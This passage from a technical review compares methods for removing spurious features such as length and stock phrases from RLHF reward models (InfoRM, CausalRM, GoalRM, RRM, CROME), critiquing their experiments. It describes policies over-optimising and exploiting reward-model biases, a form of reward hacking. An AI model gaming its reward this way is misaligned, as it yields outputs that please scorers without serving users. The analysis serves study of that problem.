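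A penalty on one feature can also increase reliance on another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Spurious features correlate with one another, so a policy that can no longer gain reward from length may exploit another feature, such as a confident tone. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none that reports enough evidence to rule this out. CRM's experiments don't rule it out either, because each measures the targeted bias, and sometimes accuracy or a win rate, but not the other biases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes a different approach with CROME, which doesn't require knowing the types of spurious attribute in advance.

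In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) object that penalties of this kind may lack formal guarantees. They assume that hidden variables generate the text and that only some of them depend on the named feature. If changes in the feature alter the probability of every event that involves the dependent variables, one can recover the independent variables up to a reversible transformation. They estimate the independent variables, then train the reward model on those alone.

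The guarantee is that the method recovers the bias-free variables, which Ng and colleagues define as the largest set independent of the named feature. If informative answers tend to be longer, informativeness is not in that set, and the reward model loses it, as it does under the unconditional CRM penalty. They also prove a result for the case where nobody names a feature. It uses several raters and treats whatever they all respond to as the true basis of preference. This requires that no spurious feature influences every rater, because if they all favour long answers, for example, the method counts length as quality.

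## Compressing and splitting the hidden state: InfoRM and CausalRM

Unlike ODIN and CRM, InfoRM and CausalRM don't need the spurious feature to be specified. InfoRM compresses the hidden state into a short, noisy vector to remove most information that doesn't help predict the raters' choices. CausalRM splits the hidden state into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. Both methods train on ordinary preference pairs, so the labels mainly determine what counts as relevant.

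### The information bottleneck

The idea of the information bottleneck is to give the reward head a short message about each response instead of the full hidden state, and to penalise every bit in that message during training. The best message would contain whatever predicts the preference and leave out the rest.

The formal version uses mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. In the 70% dataset from the beginning, knowing which response was longer lowered the best possible loss from 0.69 to 0.61, so length and label share about 0.08 units of information. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, apply the idea to reward models. With X for the text, Z for the compressed vector and Y for the raters' choice, their objective is

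maximise: I(Z; Y) − β · I(X; Z | Y)

The first term is the information the vector carries about the preference, and the second is the information it carries about the text beyond what the preference accounts for. Here β is the weight of the penalty on that extra information and is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

### InfoRM's loss

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so InfoRM optimises a bound on them. A layer on top of the hidden state h outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each entry of the compressed vector, which has 128 entries in the recommended setting. Training then adds random noise ε:

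z = m(h) + s(h) · ε

A small network g turns z into a score, and the loss is

Loss = −ln σ(g(z chosen) − g(z rejected)) + β · [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)]

The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss. Each KL term measures how far the distribution of z for that response lies from a standard normal distribution. For one entry of the vector, it equals

½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

An entry with m = 0 and s = 1 for every response is pure noise and has no penalty. For the entry to carry information, its mean must shift or its noise must decrease, and either change adds a penalty. With m = 1 and s = 0.5, for example, the penalty is 0.82.

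The KL terms limit all the information the vector holds about the text, including information that predicts the label. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it lowers the Bradley–Terry loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

### Which features survive compression

We can extend the 70% dataset by assuming that one response in each pair is also more accurate, that accuracy is unrelated to length, and that raters chose the more accurate response in 60% of pairs. If each feature had its own entry in the vector and the score were linear, we could work out whether a bottleneck would keep length or accuracy.

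Let p be the share of pairs in which the feature agrees with the label, and u the squared ratio of signal to noise in its entry. For a weak signal, the Bradley–Terry loss falls by about (2p − 1)² · u and the penalty rises by about β · u. The feature is worth encoding only if

β < (2p − 1)²

The limit on β is 0.16 for length and 0.04 for accuracy, so at InfoRM's recommended value of 0.1, the bottleneck would keep length and discard accuracy. It would weaken the effect of length by reducing the score gap between the long and short responses from 0.85 to about 0.2. But if PPO normalises the rewards, as in the CausalRM experiments, the normalisation would scale this gap up again.

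The main objection to compression as a remedy for spurious features is that neither its penalty nor its benefit depends on whether a feature makes a response better. The penalty depends on how much information the feature takes up, and the benefit on how well it predicts the labels. Miao and colleagues describe what the bottleneck removes as information irrelevant to human preferences, with length as their main example. They argue that raters value detail and that length merely comes with it. But where raters favour length itself, or where detail is harder to encode, keeping length gives a lower loss.

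Compression should still help with features that predict the labels only weakly or by accident. A reward model with thousands of inputs can find many patterns that happen to fit its training pairs, and penalising the information it retains makes it discard most of them.

### InfoRM's results

Miao and colleagues first used the gold-reward design. A gold model built on Vicuna-7B labelled the preference pairs, and the proxies had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when they flipped 25% of the labels at random. Random flips, again, don't test for a systematic bias.

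The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and policies on real human preferences, and GPT-4 compared the policies' responses. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent's reward model | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
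| Standard, with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| Average of several models' weights | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison, though only barely against weight averaging on AlpacaFarm. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, which controls for position bias but not for length bias.

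InfoRM judged fixed pairs about as accurately as the standard model, scoring 73.7% against 73.6% on the helpfulness data and 72.7% against 72.3% on the harmlessness data. The clearest gain was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 46.9%.

The evidence on length is that, on 12 datasets, policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained against the standard model. Miao and colleagues take this as proof that the bottleneck filters out length, but the standard model's policies were over-optimised and sometimes repeated themselves, so preventing over-optimisation would also shorten the responses. The comparison doesn't show how InfoRM's score changes when only a response's length changes.

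### Outliers as a sign of over-optimisation

The compressed vectors can also help detect bad responses. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark responses that showed any of a list of common failures, such as excessive caution, ignoring the request and meaningless repetition. In InfoRM's compressed space, most of the marked responses lay far from anything the model had written before reinforcement learning. In a standard reward model's hidden space, outliers did not reliably correspond to bad responses.

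The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) turns this observation into a number:

1. Encode the current policy's responses with InfoRM and group them into clusters.
2. Measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the model before reinforcement learning.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 90 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and 10 form another at a distance of 6, the index is 9 + 60 = 69, and most of it comes from the small, distant cluster.

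On the helpfulness data, the index for a policy trained against a standard reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training when one change in the index is more than ten times the average of the earlier changes. They found that jumps coincided with outliers appearing on all 16 datasets they examined.

The index is useful in practice because it needs no gold reward, but the researchers checked it against crude failures. If a policy gradually adds length or headings, its responses may never form a separate cluster, especially if some of the original model's responses were already long.

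### The 2025 extension

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the clusters with a distance that they can compute for each response during training. With μ for the mean and Σ for the covariance of the original model's compressed vectors, the Mahalanobis distance is

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. If the original responses have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 along the first axis and 5 along the second.

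Their new regulariser, IBL, subtracts this distance from the reward:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − γ · D(z)

Unlike the ordinary KL penalty, which restricts the probability of every token, IBL leaves the wording free as long as the compressed vector stays close to those of the original responses. For monitoring, Miao and colleagues also report the share of responses whose distance would have a probability below 1% under a normal distribution fitted to the original responses.

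The extension covers four language models, and some of its results are less favourable to InfoRM than those from 2024. With Qwen2.5-7B and no IBL, the InfoRM policy won 29.7% and lost 37.8% of harmlessness comparisons against a policy trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, it won 31.5% and lost 35.5%. Llama3-8B shows the same pattern by smaller margins. These comparisons contradict the paper's table captions, which call the results consistently superior. With IBL, the Qwen policy won 35.5% and lost 20.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, so a bottleneck in the reward model doesn't remove the need to constrain the policy.

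IBL uses the original model's responses as its standard of normal. It should therefore discourage any unfamiliar kind of response, including a better one, and it can't identify spurious features that were already common in the original model's responses.

### GoalRM: shaping the hidden state with the labels

CausalRM's experiments use another baseline, GoalRM, which changes the hidden state without a bottleneck. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, add a contrastive loss to the Bradley–Terry loss:

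Contrastive loss = −ln σ(cos(a, b)) − ln [1 − σ(cos(c, d))]

Here a and b are hidden states at an earlier and a later position in the chosen response, while c is from a random position in the chosen response and d from a random position in the rejected one. Training makes a and b more similar and c and d less similar, so the hidden state of a partial response should indicate whether the finished response will be good.

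For mathematics, Nath and colleagues paired correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. It rose by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks whose training problems they had used, and by 0.04 on average on five others. The share of problems solved was 1.7 points higher on average after PPO with this reward model than after PPO with the standard one. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.5%.

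The contrastive loss uses the same labels as the Bradley–Terry loss. The model can lower it by encoding any property shared by chosen responses and missing from rejected ones, whether sound reasoning or a verbose style.

### CausalRM: two parts and an adversary

CausalRM, by Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind GRM), extends the bottleneck by mapping the hidden state to two noisy vectors. The "causal" vector z_c has 128 entries, and the "non-causal" vector z_nc, which is meant to hold the unwanted information, has 512.

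```
           +--> z_c  --> reward head --> score
           |
hidden ----+--> z_c and z_nc together --> reconstruction of hidden state
state      |
           +--> z_nc --> gradient reversal --> adversary's score
```

The reward head sees only z_c. The full objective is

minimise: L_pref + λ₁ · KL(z_c) + λ₂ · L_rec + λ₃ · KL(z_nc) − λ₄ · L_adv

| Term | What it measures | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
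| L_pref | Bradley–Terry loss of the score from z_c | 1 | Makes z_c predict the preference |
| KL(z_c) | Distance of z_c from a standard normal | 0.001 | Charges for information in z_c |
| L_rec | Squared error in rebuilding h from both parts | 0.001 | Stops the parts from discarding most of h |
| KL(z_nc) | Distance of z_nc from a standard normal | 0.001 | Keeps z_nc from growing without limit |
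| L_adv | Bradley–Terry loss of the adversary's score from z_nc | 0.05 | Removes preference information from z_nc |

The adversary is a linear head trained to predict the raters' choices from z_nc. Training updates its weights to reduce L_adv and, because of the minus sign in the objective, updates the rest of the network to increase L_adv. A gradient reversal layer allows both updates in one training step. It leaves z_nc unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass, before the gradient reaches the encoder and the backbone. If the adversary finds a direction in z_nc that predicts the preference, the network learns to remove that direction.

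The extra parts are small. Training the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model took 6.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for a standard reward model.

### Where the adversary sends length

Yang and colleagues intend z_nc to hold length, style and sycophancy, but the adversary removes from z_nc whatever predicts the labels. If raters favour long answers, length predicts the labels, so the adversary would remove it. The reconstruction loss still requires the two parts together to preserve the hidden state, including its information about length, so the easiest place left to encode length is z_c, which the reward head reads.

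The penalty on z_c is too small to keep length out. By the calculation above, a weight of 0.001 excludes only features that agree with the label in fewer than about 52% of pairs. In the 70% dataset, training would therefore put length in the "causal" part, z_c, and leave features that don't predict the label, such as the prompt's topic, in z_nc. The split would then separate predictive from unpredictive information rather than quality from bias.

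The reversed gradient reaches the backbone, so training might remove length from the hidden state altogether instead of moving it. A linear adversary probably finds the simplest predictors first, and a fixed phrase or a length bias is often simpler than quality. This could work against shortcuts, but the Bradley–Terry loss would push the same features back into the hidden state, and the objective doesn't guarantee which effect is stronger.

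The paper's theorem doesn't resolve the objection, because it assumes data from several environments. If these environments differ only in their spurious features, and the learned representation has the same distribution in all of them, CausalRM can recover the true causal part, up to a reversible transformation. Such data would show which features are spurious, but the training objective uses one set of preference pairs and has no term for environments. Yang and colleagues suggest controlled variation across environments as future work.

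### Results in mathematics

For mathematics, the researchers used the pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the GoalRM experiments and built every reward model and policy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The in-distribution problems came from GSM8K and MATH, and the out-of-distribution problems came from five other benchmarks. Each result is an average over three runs.

| Reward model | GSM8K pairs | MATH pairs | In-distribution average | Out-of-distribution average |
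|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.5% | 60.2% | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| GoalRM | 80.3% | 56.2% | 68.3% | 82.2% |
| InfoRM | 74.1% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 82.5% |
| CausalRM | 81.7% | 58.4% | 70.1% | 85.6% |

CausalRM is 2.2 points more accurate than the standard model on the in-distribution average. The gain comes entirely from GSM8K, because the standard model is better on the harder MATH problems.

The differences are larger for policies trained with PPO, whose final answers the researchers checked against the known solutions.

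| Policy trained against | GSM8K | MATH | In-distribution average | Out-of-distribution average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting point) | 80.4% | 53.3% | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 85.5% | 50.1% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 89.4% | 55.6% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 71.0% | 24.9% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 91.8% | 56.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The standard reward model was the most accurate on MATH pairs, but the policy trained against it fell from 53.3% to 50.1% on MATH, while CausalRM's policy gained 2.8 points. Accuracy on fixed pairs is evidently a poor predictor of how a policy will perform once it optimises the score. GoalRM is CausalRM's closest competitor, and trails it on MATH by half a point, which is less than the variation between runs.

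The best evidence that CausalRM responds to the content comes from an editing test. The researchers changed only the final answer in correct solutions to a wrong one, and also replaced wrong final answers with correct ones.

| Reward model | Score falls when the answer becomes wrong | Score rises when the answer becomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| GoalRM | 70.1% | 70.9% |
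| InfoRM | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% |

This is close to a true counterfactual comparison, because the rest of the text stays the same. It shows that CausalRM responds more reliably to the feature that matters, but it doesn't measure how much the model responds to irrelevant features.

Mathematics is also a favourable case for the method. Each label comes from checking the answer, so no rater can be swayed by length or tone. The results therefore can't show whether CausalRM resists biased labels.

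### Explaining InfoRM's collapse

InfoRM's policy fell from 66.9% to 48.0% in this experiment, although it beat the standard model in almost all of the tests by Miao and colleagues. The two sets of results come from different tasks and settings, and different people ran the baseline.

Yang and colleagues traced much of the fall to formatting. As PPO continued, the InfoRM policy often wrote solutions that broke off before giving the final answer in the required box, so the grader had no answer to check. The score of 48.0% therefore doesn't mean the policy had lost that much mathematical ability. The reward model was still at fault, because it gave high scores to solutions without an answer.

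InfoRM's compression was probably too strong for this task. Yang and colleagues gave CausalRM a KL weight of 0.001 but gave InfoRM 0.1, the value its developers recommend. Miao and colleagues had found 0.1 to be best on dialogue about harmlessness, and their search included values down to 0.001. In CausalRM's own sensitivity tests, accuracy had already begun to fall at 0.01. If the two implementations scale the penalty in the same way, InfoRM's penalty was ten times as strong as that.

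The editing test fits this explanation. When an edit made the final answer wrong, InfoRM's score fell in only 29.1% of cases, although it fell on average. A score that ignored the final answer but varied at random would fall about half the time. Many edits may have left InfoRM's score unchanged because the bottleneck removed information about the final answer.

Yang and colleagues cite the 2025 version of InfoRM as their baseline, but they describe only its bottleneck and don't mention IBL, the penalty its developers added to stabilise reinforcement learning. They say they strictly followed the official settings, which is fair for a comparison but leaves InfoRM untuned for mathematics. By contrast, they tested different weights for CausalRM on the same seven mathematics benchmarks they report, and found that accuracy peaked near the chosen values.

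The collapse is therefore good evidence that InfoRM's default settings don't transfer to mathematics, but weak evidence against the bottleneck itself. An InfoRM run with a weight of 0.001 would have helped show which was at fault. Both groups set up the baselines for their own methods, so an independent test would be more convincing than either comparison.

### Results in dialogue

For dialogue, the researchers trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. CausalRM's accuracy was 72.3% on this data and 62.3% on four out-of-distribution sets, compared with 70.6% and 59.7% for the standard model. Qwen3-Max, a language model from Alibaba, then compared the CausalRM policy's responses with those of the other policies.

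| Opponent | In-distribution: win / tie / loss | Out-of-distribution: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.2 / 21.6 / 6.2 | 60.5 / 28.9 / 10.6 |
| Standard | 54.8 / 33.1 / 12.1 | 51.3 / 32.6 / 16.1 |
| InfoRM | 45.5 / 37.6 / 16.9 | 38.7 / 41.8 / 19.5 |
| GoalRM | 42.3 / 41.6 / 16.1 | 31.6 / 50.6 / 17.8 |

Many comparisons were ties, so a win rate below 50% can still be a clear lead. Two other judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-k2.5, also preferred CausalRM on average against every opponent. InfoRM didn't collapse here, which again suggests that its failure in mathematics was specific to that task. The judges saw whole responses, and the paper describes no correction for length, so a shared bias towards longer answers could affect all three judges' results.

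### A flat score across lengths

Yang and colleagues also grouped the correct solutions in the mathematics test sets by length and averaged each reward model's normalised score within each group. CausalRM's averages were almost the same at every length, with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the variant with a single latent part. The baselines gave noticeably lower scores to long solutions.

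This compares different responses, an approach Reber and colleagues criticised as a measure of length bias. Long solutions usually belong to harder problems, and a reward model may be less certain about those. A flat average doesn't establish invariance either. The researchers could have isolated length by lengthening individual solutions, much as they edited the final answers.

They also trained versions of ODIN and the CRM penalty with length as the named feature. The standard deviations were 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for CRM, both worse than CausalRM's, even though CausalRM was trained without a named feature. A strong enough penalty on length should flatten this curve, so the settings for these baselines may have been too weak, or chosen with too much caution about losing accuracy.

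### The planted prefix

The result that counts most against the objection comes from an experiment with a planted phrase. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in the dialogue data and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained each reward model on the altered pairs. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both chosen and rejected responses, so it no longer predicted which response was chosen.

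| Reward model | Accuracy, in-distribution | Change | Accuracy, out-of-distribution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 | 53.9% | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 | 56.9% | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 | 57.3% | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 | 61.2% | −1.1 |

The changes are in percentage points, relative to the same method trained on unaltered data. (The researchers call this a test of sycophancy, but like the CRM experiment it tests only a fixed opening phrase.)

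If the phrase was added to each response independently, exactly one response had it in 68% of the training pairs, and in 94% of those pairs it was the chosen response. The phrase therefore predicts the label better than any of these reward models does on ordinary dialogue. If the objection above is right, both bottleneck methods should have kept the phrase.

Under the same assumption, exactly one response has the phrase in 42% of the test pairs. A reward model that chose by the phrase alone would be right on half of these. If CausalRM did this and kept its accuracy on the other pairs, its overall accuracy would fall by about nine points, but it fell by only 1.7. So either training gave the phrase little weight, or the model used it in a way that had little effect on test accuracy.

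This result contradicts the simple form of the objection, which describes the best solution to the training objective. One pass through the data may not reach that solution. The reversed gradient could have removed the phrase from the backbone before the reward head came to depend on it. Injected noise may also matter, because InfoRM has no adversary and still lost much less than the standard model. Neither explanation implies that the method can distinguish a stock phrase from real quality, and a bias spread through the whole text, like verbosity, may behave differently from a fixed opening.

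### What the ablations reveal

Yang and colleagues removed one part of CausalRM at a time. The table combines their results for mathematics and for the planted phrase, with the standard model's figures for comparison.

| Version | Mathematics, in-distribution | Mathematics, out-of-distribution | Planted phrase, in-distribution | Planted phrase, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |
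| One part instead of two | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| No reconstruction | 68.5% | 83.1% | 70.2% | 58.6% |
| No adversary | 67.0% | 81.5% | 67.3% | 57.2% |
| No KL term on z_c | 67.3% | 81.1% | 70.1% | 57.1% |
| No KL term on z_nc | 64.0% | 81.6% | 63.9% | 59.0% |
| Neither KL term | 60.4% | 74.6% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Standard model | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |

The full method is best in every column, but the results don't fit the explanation that compressing z_c excludes the planted phrase. If it did, removing the KL term on z_c should have hurt most, but that lowered in-distribution accuracy by only half a point, while removing the KL term on z_nc lowered it by 6.7 points. The reward head never reads z_nc, so its KL term can affect the score only by changing how the shared backbone and encoder train.

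The adversary helps, but even without it the model beats the standard one by eight points on the planted phrase. In mathematics, removing any part except the reconstruction loss makes the model less accurate than the standard one on both averages. The parts may depend on one another, or the weights may suit only the full combination, since the researchers kept the other weights fixed when they removed a part.

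The four-point gain that Yang and colleagues credit to splitting the hidden state could come partly or wholly from weaker compression. They describe the one-part version as equivalent to InfoRM, and its figures match the InfoRM baseline exactly on every benchmark. If it is the same model as InfoRM, it has a KL weight of 0.1, while the two-part version has a weight of 0.001 and so is compressed less.

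The reconstruction loss is the part most likely to favour real quality without relying on the labels, because it preserves features from pretraining, as GRM's text-generation loss does. Removing it lowered scores by 0.4 to 2.6 points, with the larger drops out of distribution, which is consistent with this explanation. But it also preserves information about length and tone. And as the loss is written in the paper, the backbone can reduce the reconstruction error by making the hidden state simpler.

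All these ablations measure accuracy or the spread of scores across lengths, so they don't show what information each part contains. A direct test would train a small classifier to predict length, or the presence of the planted phrase, from z_c and z_nc separately. The classifier should succeed with z_nc and fail with z_c if the split works as intended, and do the opposite if the adversary moves predictive features into the part that the reward head reads.

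## Training on counterfactual pairs: RRM, length-controlled pairs and CROME

InfoRM and CausalRM train on the original preference pairs, so neither gets new evidence about features that always occur together. Another approach adds pairs in which those features appear separately. Each new pair needs a label, and choosing it requires a judgement about which features should count.

### What a new pair can add

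In the dataset where every longer response is also more detailed, the loss depends only on *a* + *b*, the points for detail plus the points for length. Suppose a researcher adds a pair of responses with equal detail and different lengths. The score gap on this pair is *b* alone, so its label says what *b* should be. If the label is a tie, the loss for a score gap of Δ is

Tie loss = −½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

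The loss is lowest when the reward gap Δ is 0, where it equals 0.69, and it rises to 0.78 when the gap is 0.85. The reward model can now fit every pair by putting all the weight on detail.

Ties are less effective when the raters favour length itself, because the original labels still train the model to prefer longer responses. In the dataset where raters chose the longer response in 70% of pairs, the best gap for a length-only model was 0.85. Adding one tie per original pair lowers it to 0.41 and adding ten lowers it to 0.07, but no number of ties removes it entirely.

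If length adds a fixed number of points to the score, those points cancel when the model compares two responses of the same length, and the gradient on the length weight is zero. Training only on such pairs should therefore neither create a length bias nor remove an existing one.

### RRM: answers to other prompts

Robust reward model training (RRM), which Tianqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, creates new pairs without writing any new text. (They are a different group from the one behind RM-Bench.) RRM reuses responses under prompts they were not written for. Whether a response answers the prompt depends on both texts, whereas its length and layout depend on the response alone:

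```
prompt and response --> how well it answers --> label
response alone -------> length and layout ----> label
```

Moving a response to another prompt removes its relevance and leaves its length and layout unchanged.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, the CROME paper, uses RRM as its main baseline. According to the paper, RRM trains on pairs in which one response answers the prompt and the other answers a different prompt, and the relevant answer is always preferred. RRM also uses "query-independent" pairs, the paper's term for pairs in which neither response answers the prompt, so the natural label is a tie.

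Whether the first kind of pair breaks the link between length and the label depends on which responses are used as winners and losers. In the 70% dataset, half of all responses are long, but 70% of the chosen ones are. If the winner is always a chosen response and the loser is a random response from another prompt, the longer response wins in 70% of the pairs with unequal lengths, the same as before. The link disappears if the losers were also chosen responses under their own prompts, or if the relevant answer is a chosen response in half the pairs and a rejected one in the other half.

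Even with this balance, pairs that contrast a response with an irrelevant one mainly teach relevance, and they do little to reduce a length bias once the model has learned to recognise relevance. Suppose relevance is worth 5 points and the longer response gets an extra 0.85. The model then gives the right answer a probability close to 1 whichever response is longer, so the loss is close to zero. The average gradient reducing the length bonus is about 0.006 per pair, compared with 0.2 for a long and a short response labelled as a tie.

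The CROME researchers ran RRM themselves, and their results fit this explanation. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from Google's Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1% with ordinary training and 83.5% with RRM. The largest gain was on the hard chat questions, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 69.2%. They also trained policies by DPO, using a pairwise version of each reward model to choose the better responses. With RRM, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 56.2%, compared with 52.4% for ordinary training, but its answers were 6% longer.

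### Pairs that hold content or length fixed

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, try to separate length from content by rewriting responses. They started with 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one. They used GPT-4o-mini to write about 945,000 variants of the responses, half with the same content at a new length and half with new content at about the same length. They defined "same length" by sorting responses into five bins, such as 98 to 204 tokens.

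One of their originals is a short reply about the musician Billy Joel. It calls an album his fourth, mentions the success of *The Stranger* and says he has been active since the 1970s. One variant adds filler such as "it's worth mentioning that" without changing the content. Another is the same length as the original but changes the fourth album to the fifth, *The Stranger* to *Glass Houses* and the 1970s to the 1980s.

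The first kind of variant helps find and correct length bias. Suppose a reward model scores a 300-token response A above an 80-token response B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to the length of B, producing A′. If B scores higher than A′, the preference has flipped. When more than half of the comparisons for a pair flip, Kim and colleagues conclude that A won because of its length and train the new reward model to prefer B to A′.

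That conclusion requires A′ to keep everything of value in A. If the shortening removed useful detail, B may be better than A′ but not better than A. The conclusion also depends on the model that scores the comparisons. Kim and colleagues discarded the original labels and rescored the pairs with a model they identify only as OpenLLaMA-3B, which flagged 47% of the pairs as length-biased. OpenLLaMA-3B is the name of a base language model, and if the scoring model had no reward training, its scores would be weak evidence of which response is better.

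Training always favours the original response over the second kind of variant, on the assumption that the rewrite is worse. That assumption holds for the invented album details. But the variant produced by an instruction to elaborate adds two correct song titles to the reply about Billy Joel, and a reader might well prefer it to the original.

These labels also introduce a new shortcut. In just over half of the 412,000 training pairs, the two responses differ in content, and the preferred response is always an original while the rejected one is a rewrite by GPT-4o-mini. The rejected response is also a rewrite whenever B is preferred to a shortened A′. A reward model could therefore fit much of the data by giving lower scores to GPT-4o-mini's phrasing.

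Kim and colleagues checked the rewrites with a classifier that judges whether two responses have the same content. But they trained the classifier on these same rewrites and based each label on the instruction given to GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini changed the content when told to preserve it, the classifier was still trained to treat the two responses as having the same content. The classifier rejected about 1% or less of the variants.

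### Less length bias, but accuracy near chance

The researchers compared an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model, their own version of ODIN, and three models trained on the new pairs. One of the three started from the base language model. The other two started from the existing reward model, one with all of its weights updated and the other with only a small LoRA addition trained. The third column covers human comparisons in which the preferred response was at least two length bins shorter than the other.

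| Reward model | RewardBench | Preferred response much shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 48.6% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| New pairs, from the base model | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| New pairs, all weights | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| New pairs, LoRA | 49.7% | 24.8% |

The existing model picked the longer response in three quarters of the cases where people preferred the much shorter one. Two of the new models were right about half the time, which is a large improvement but about what guessing would achieve. All five models also score close to the guessing rate of 50% on RewardBench. Training all the weights lowered accuracy on the ordinary chat questions from 71.8% to 49.1%. The clearest sign that the new pairs taught the model about content is the rise in its factuality score on RewardBench 2, from 36.4% to 46.1% on questions with four options.

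The LoRA model kept all of its length bias. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limits of partial fine-tuning. A more specific reason, based on the gradient argument, may be that their training pairs match responses for length and so barely change the weight the model already gives to length. Retraining all the parameters could erase the bias as a side effect, along with other things the model had learned.

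The policy results look much better. Kim and colleagues trained policies by PPO and compared their answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat. The two policies trained with the new reward models had length-controlled win rates of 36% and 37%, compared with 19% for the policy trained with the existing reward model and 17% for the policy before PPO. Their answers were about half as long, and their raw win rates were slightly higher. The policies ranked in the same order against two stronger Llama models.

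This improvement is hard to explain, because the reward models score near chance on RewardBench. An uninformative reward would have left the policy's answers at about their original length, so these models probably penalise length in the responses the policy writes. ODIN's policy wrote equally short answers and won only 12% of comparisons, but it was trained with a different PPO implementation and settings. The paper describes Llama-2-7B-chat as the opponent in some places and as the judge in others. An independent comparison with a stronger judge would help show what the policies gained.

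### How CROME builds its pairs

CROME, from Google DeepMind and university researchers, rewrites answers to change their quality without directly changing their style. Its causal model separates an answer's spurious attributes from its causal ones, which determine its true quality. The researchers assume that the causal attributes would relate to quality in the same way if the raters or answer writers were different, while the spurious correlations could change. As in the multi-rater method of Ng and colleagues, a bias that nearly all raters share would be mistaken for quality. In practice, the researchers use a language model to choose which attributes to treat as causal.

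1. **Naming the attributes.** Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the question and two answers and lists five attributes that matter for this question, with weights. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
2. **Rewriting.** Gemini improves the rejected answer on one attribute at a time and worsens the chosen answer in the same way, with instructions to leave everything else alone. To reduce accuracy, for example, it wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". An improved version beats its original, and an original beats its worsened version. A language model then checks whether each rewrite changed only the intended attribute.
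3. **Creating ties.** CROME takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. In one example, two summaries of the themes of a seventeenth-century play become answers to a question about the serial connections RS232 and RS485. Neither is any use, so the label is a tie.
4. **Filtering.** An ordinary reward model scores all the new pairs, and CROME keeps those that it gets wrong or is unsure about.

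The original dataset has about 60,000 pairs. Rewriting and mixing expand it to 21 times that size, and filtering reduces it to about 3.5 times the original. Gemini's improved rewrites are labelled as preferred and its worsened rewrites as rejected, so its phrasing doesn't predict the label, at least before filtering. This avoids the shortcut in the pairs of Kim and colleagues.

### The loss and the filter

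With Δ for the score gap between the two answers in a pair, CROME minimises

Loss = −Σ ln σ(Δ) − λ · Σ ½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

The first sum covers the original and rewritten pairs, and Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The second sum covers the ties, and λ is 1 in the experiments. (The published formula has an extra minus sign before the tie term, which would reward large gaps between tied answers. The text describes the version given here.)

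The filter keeps a pair if

|p − t| > 0.2

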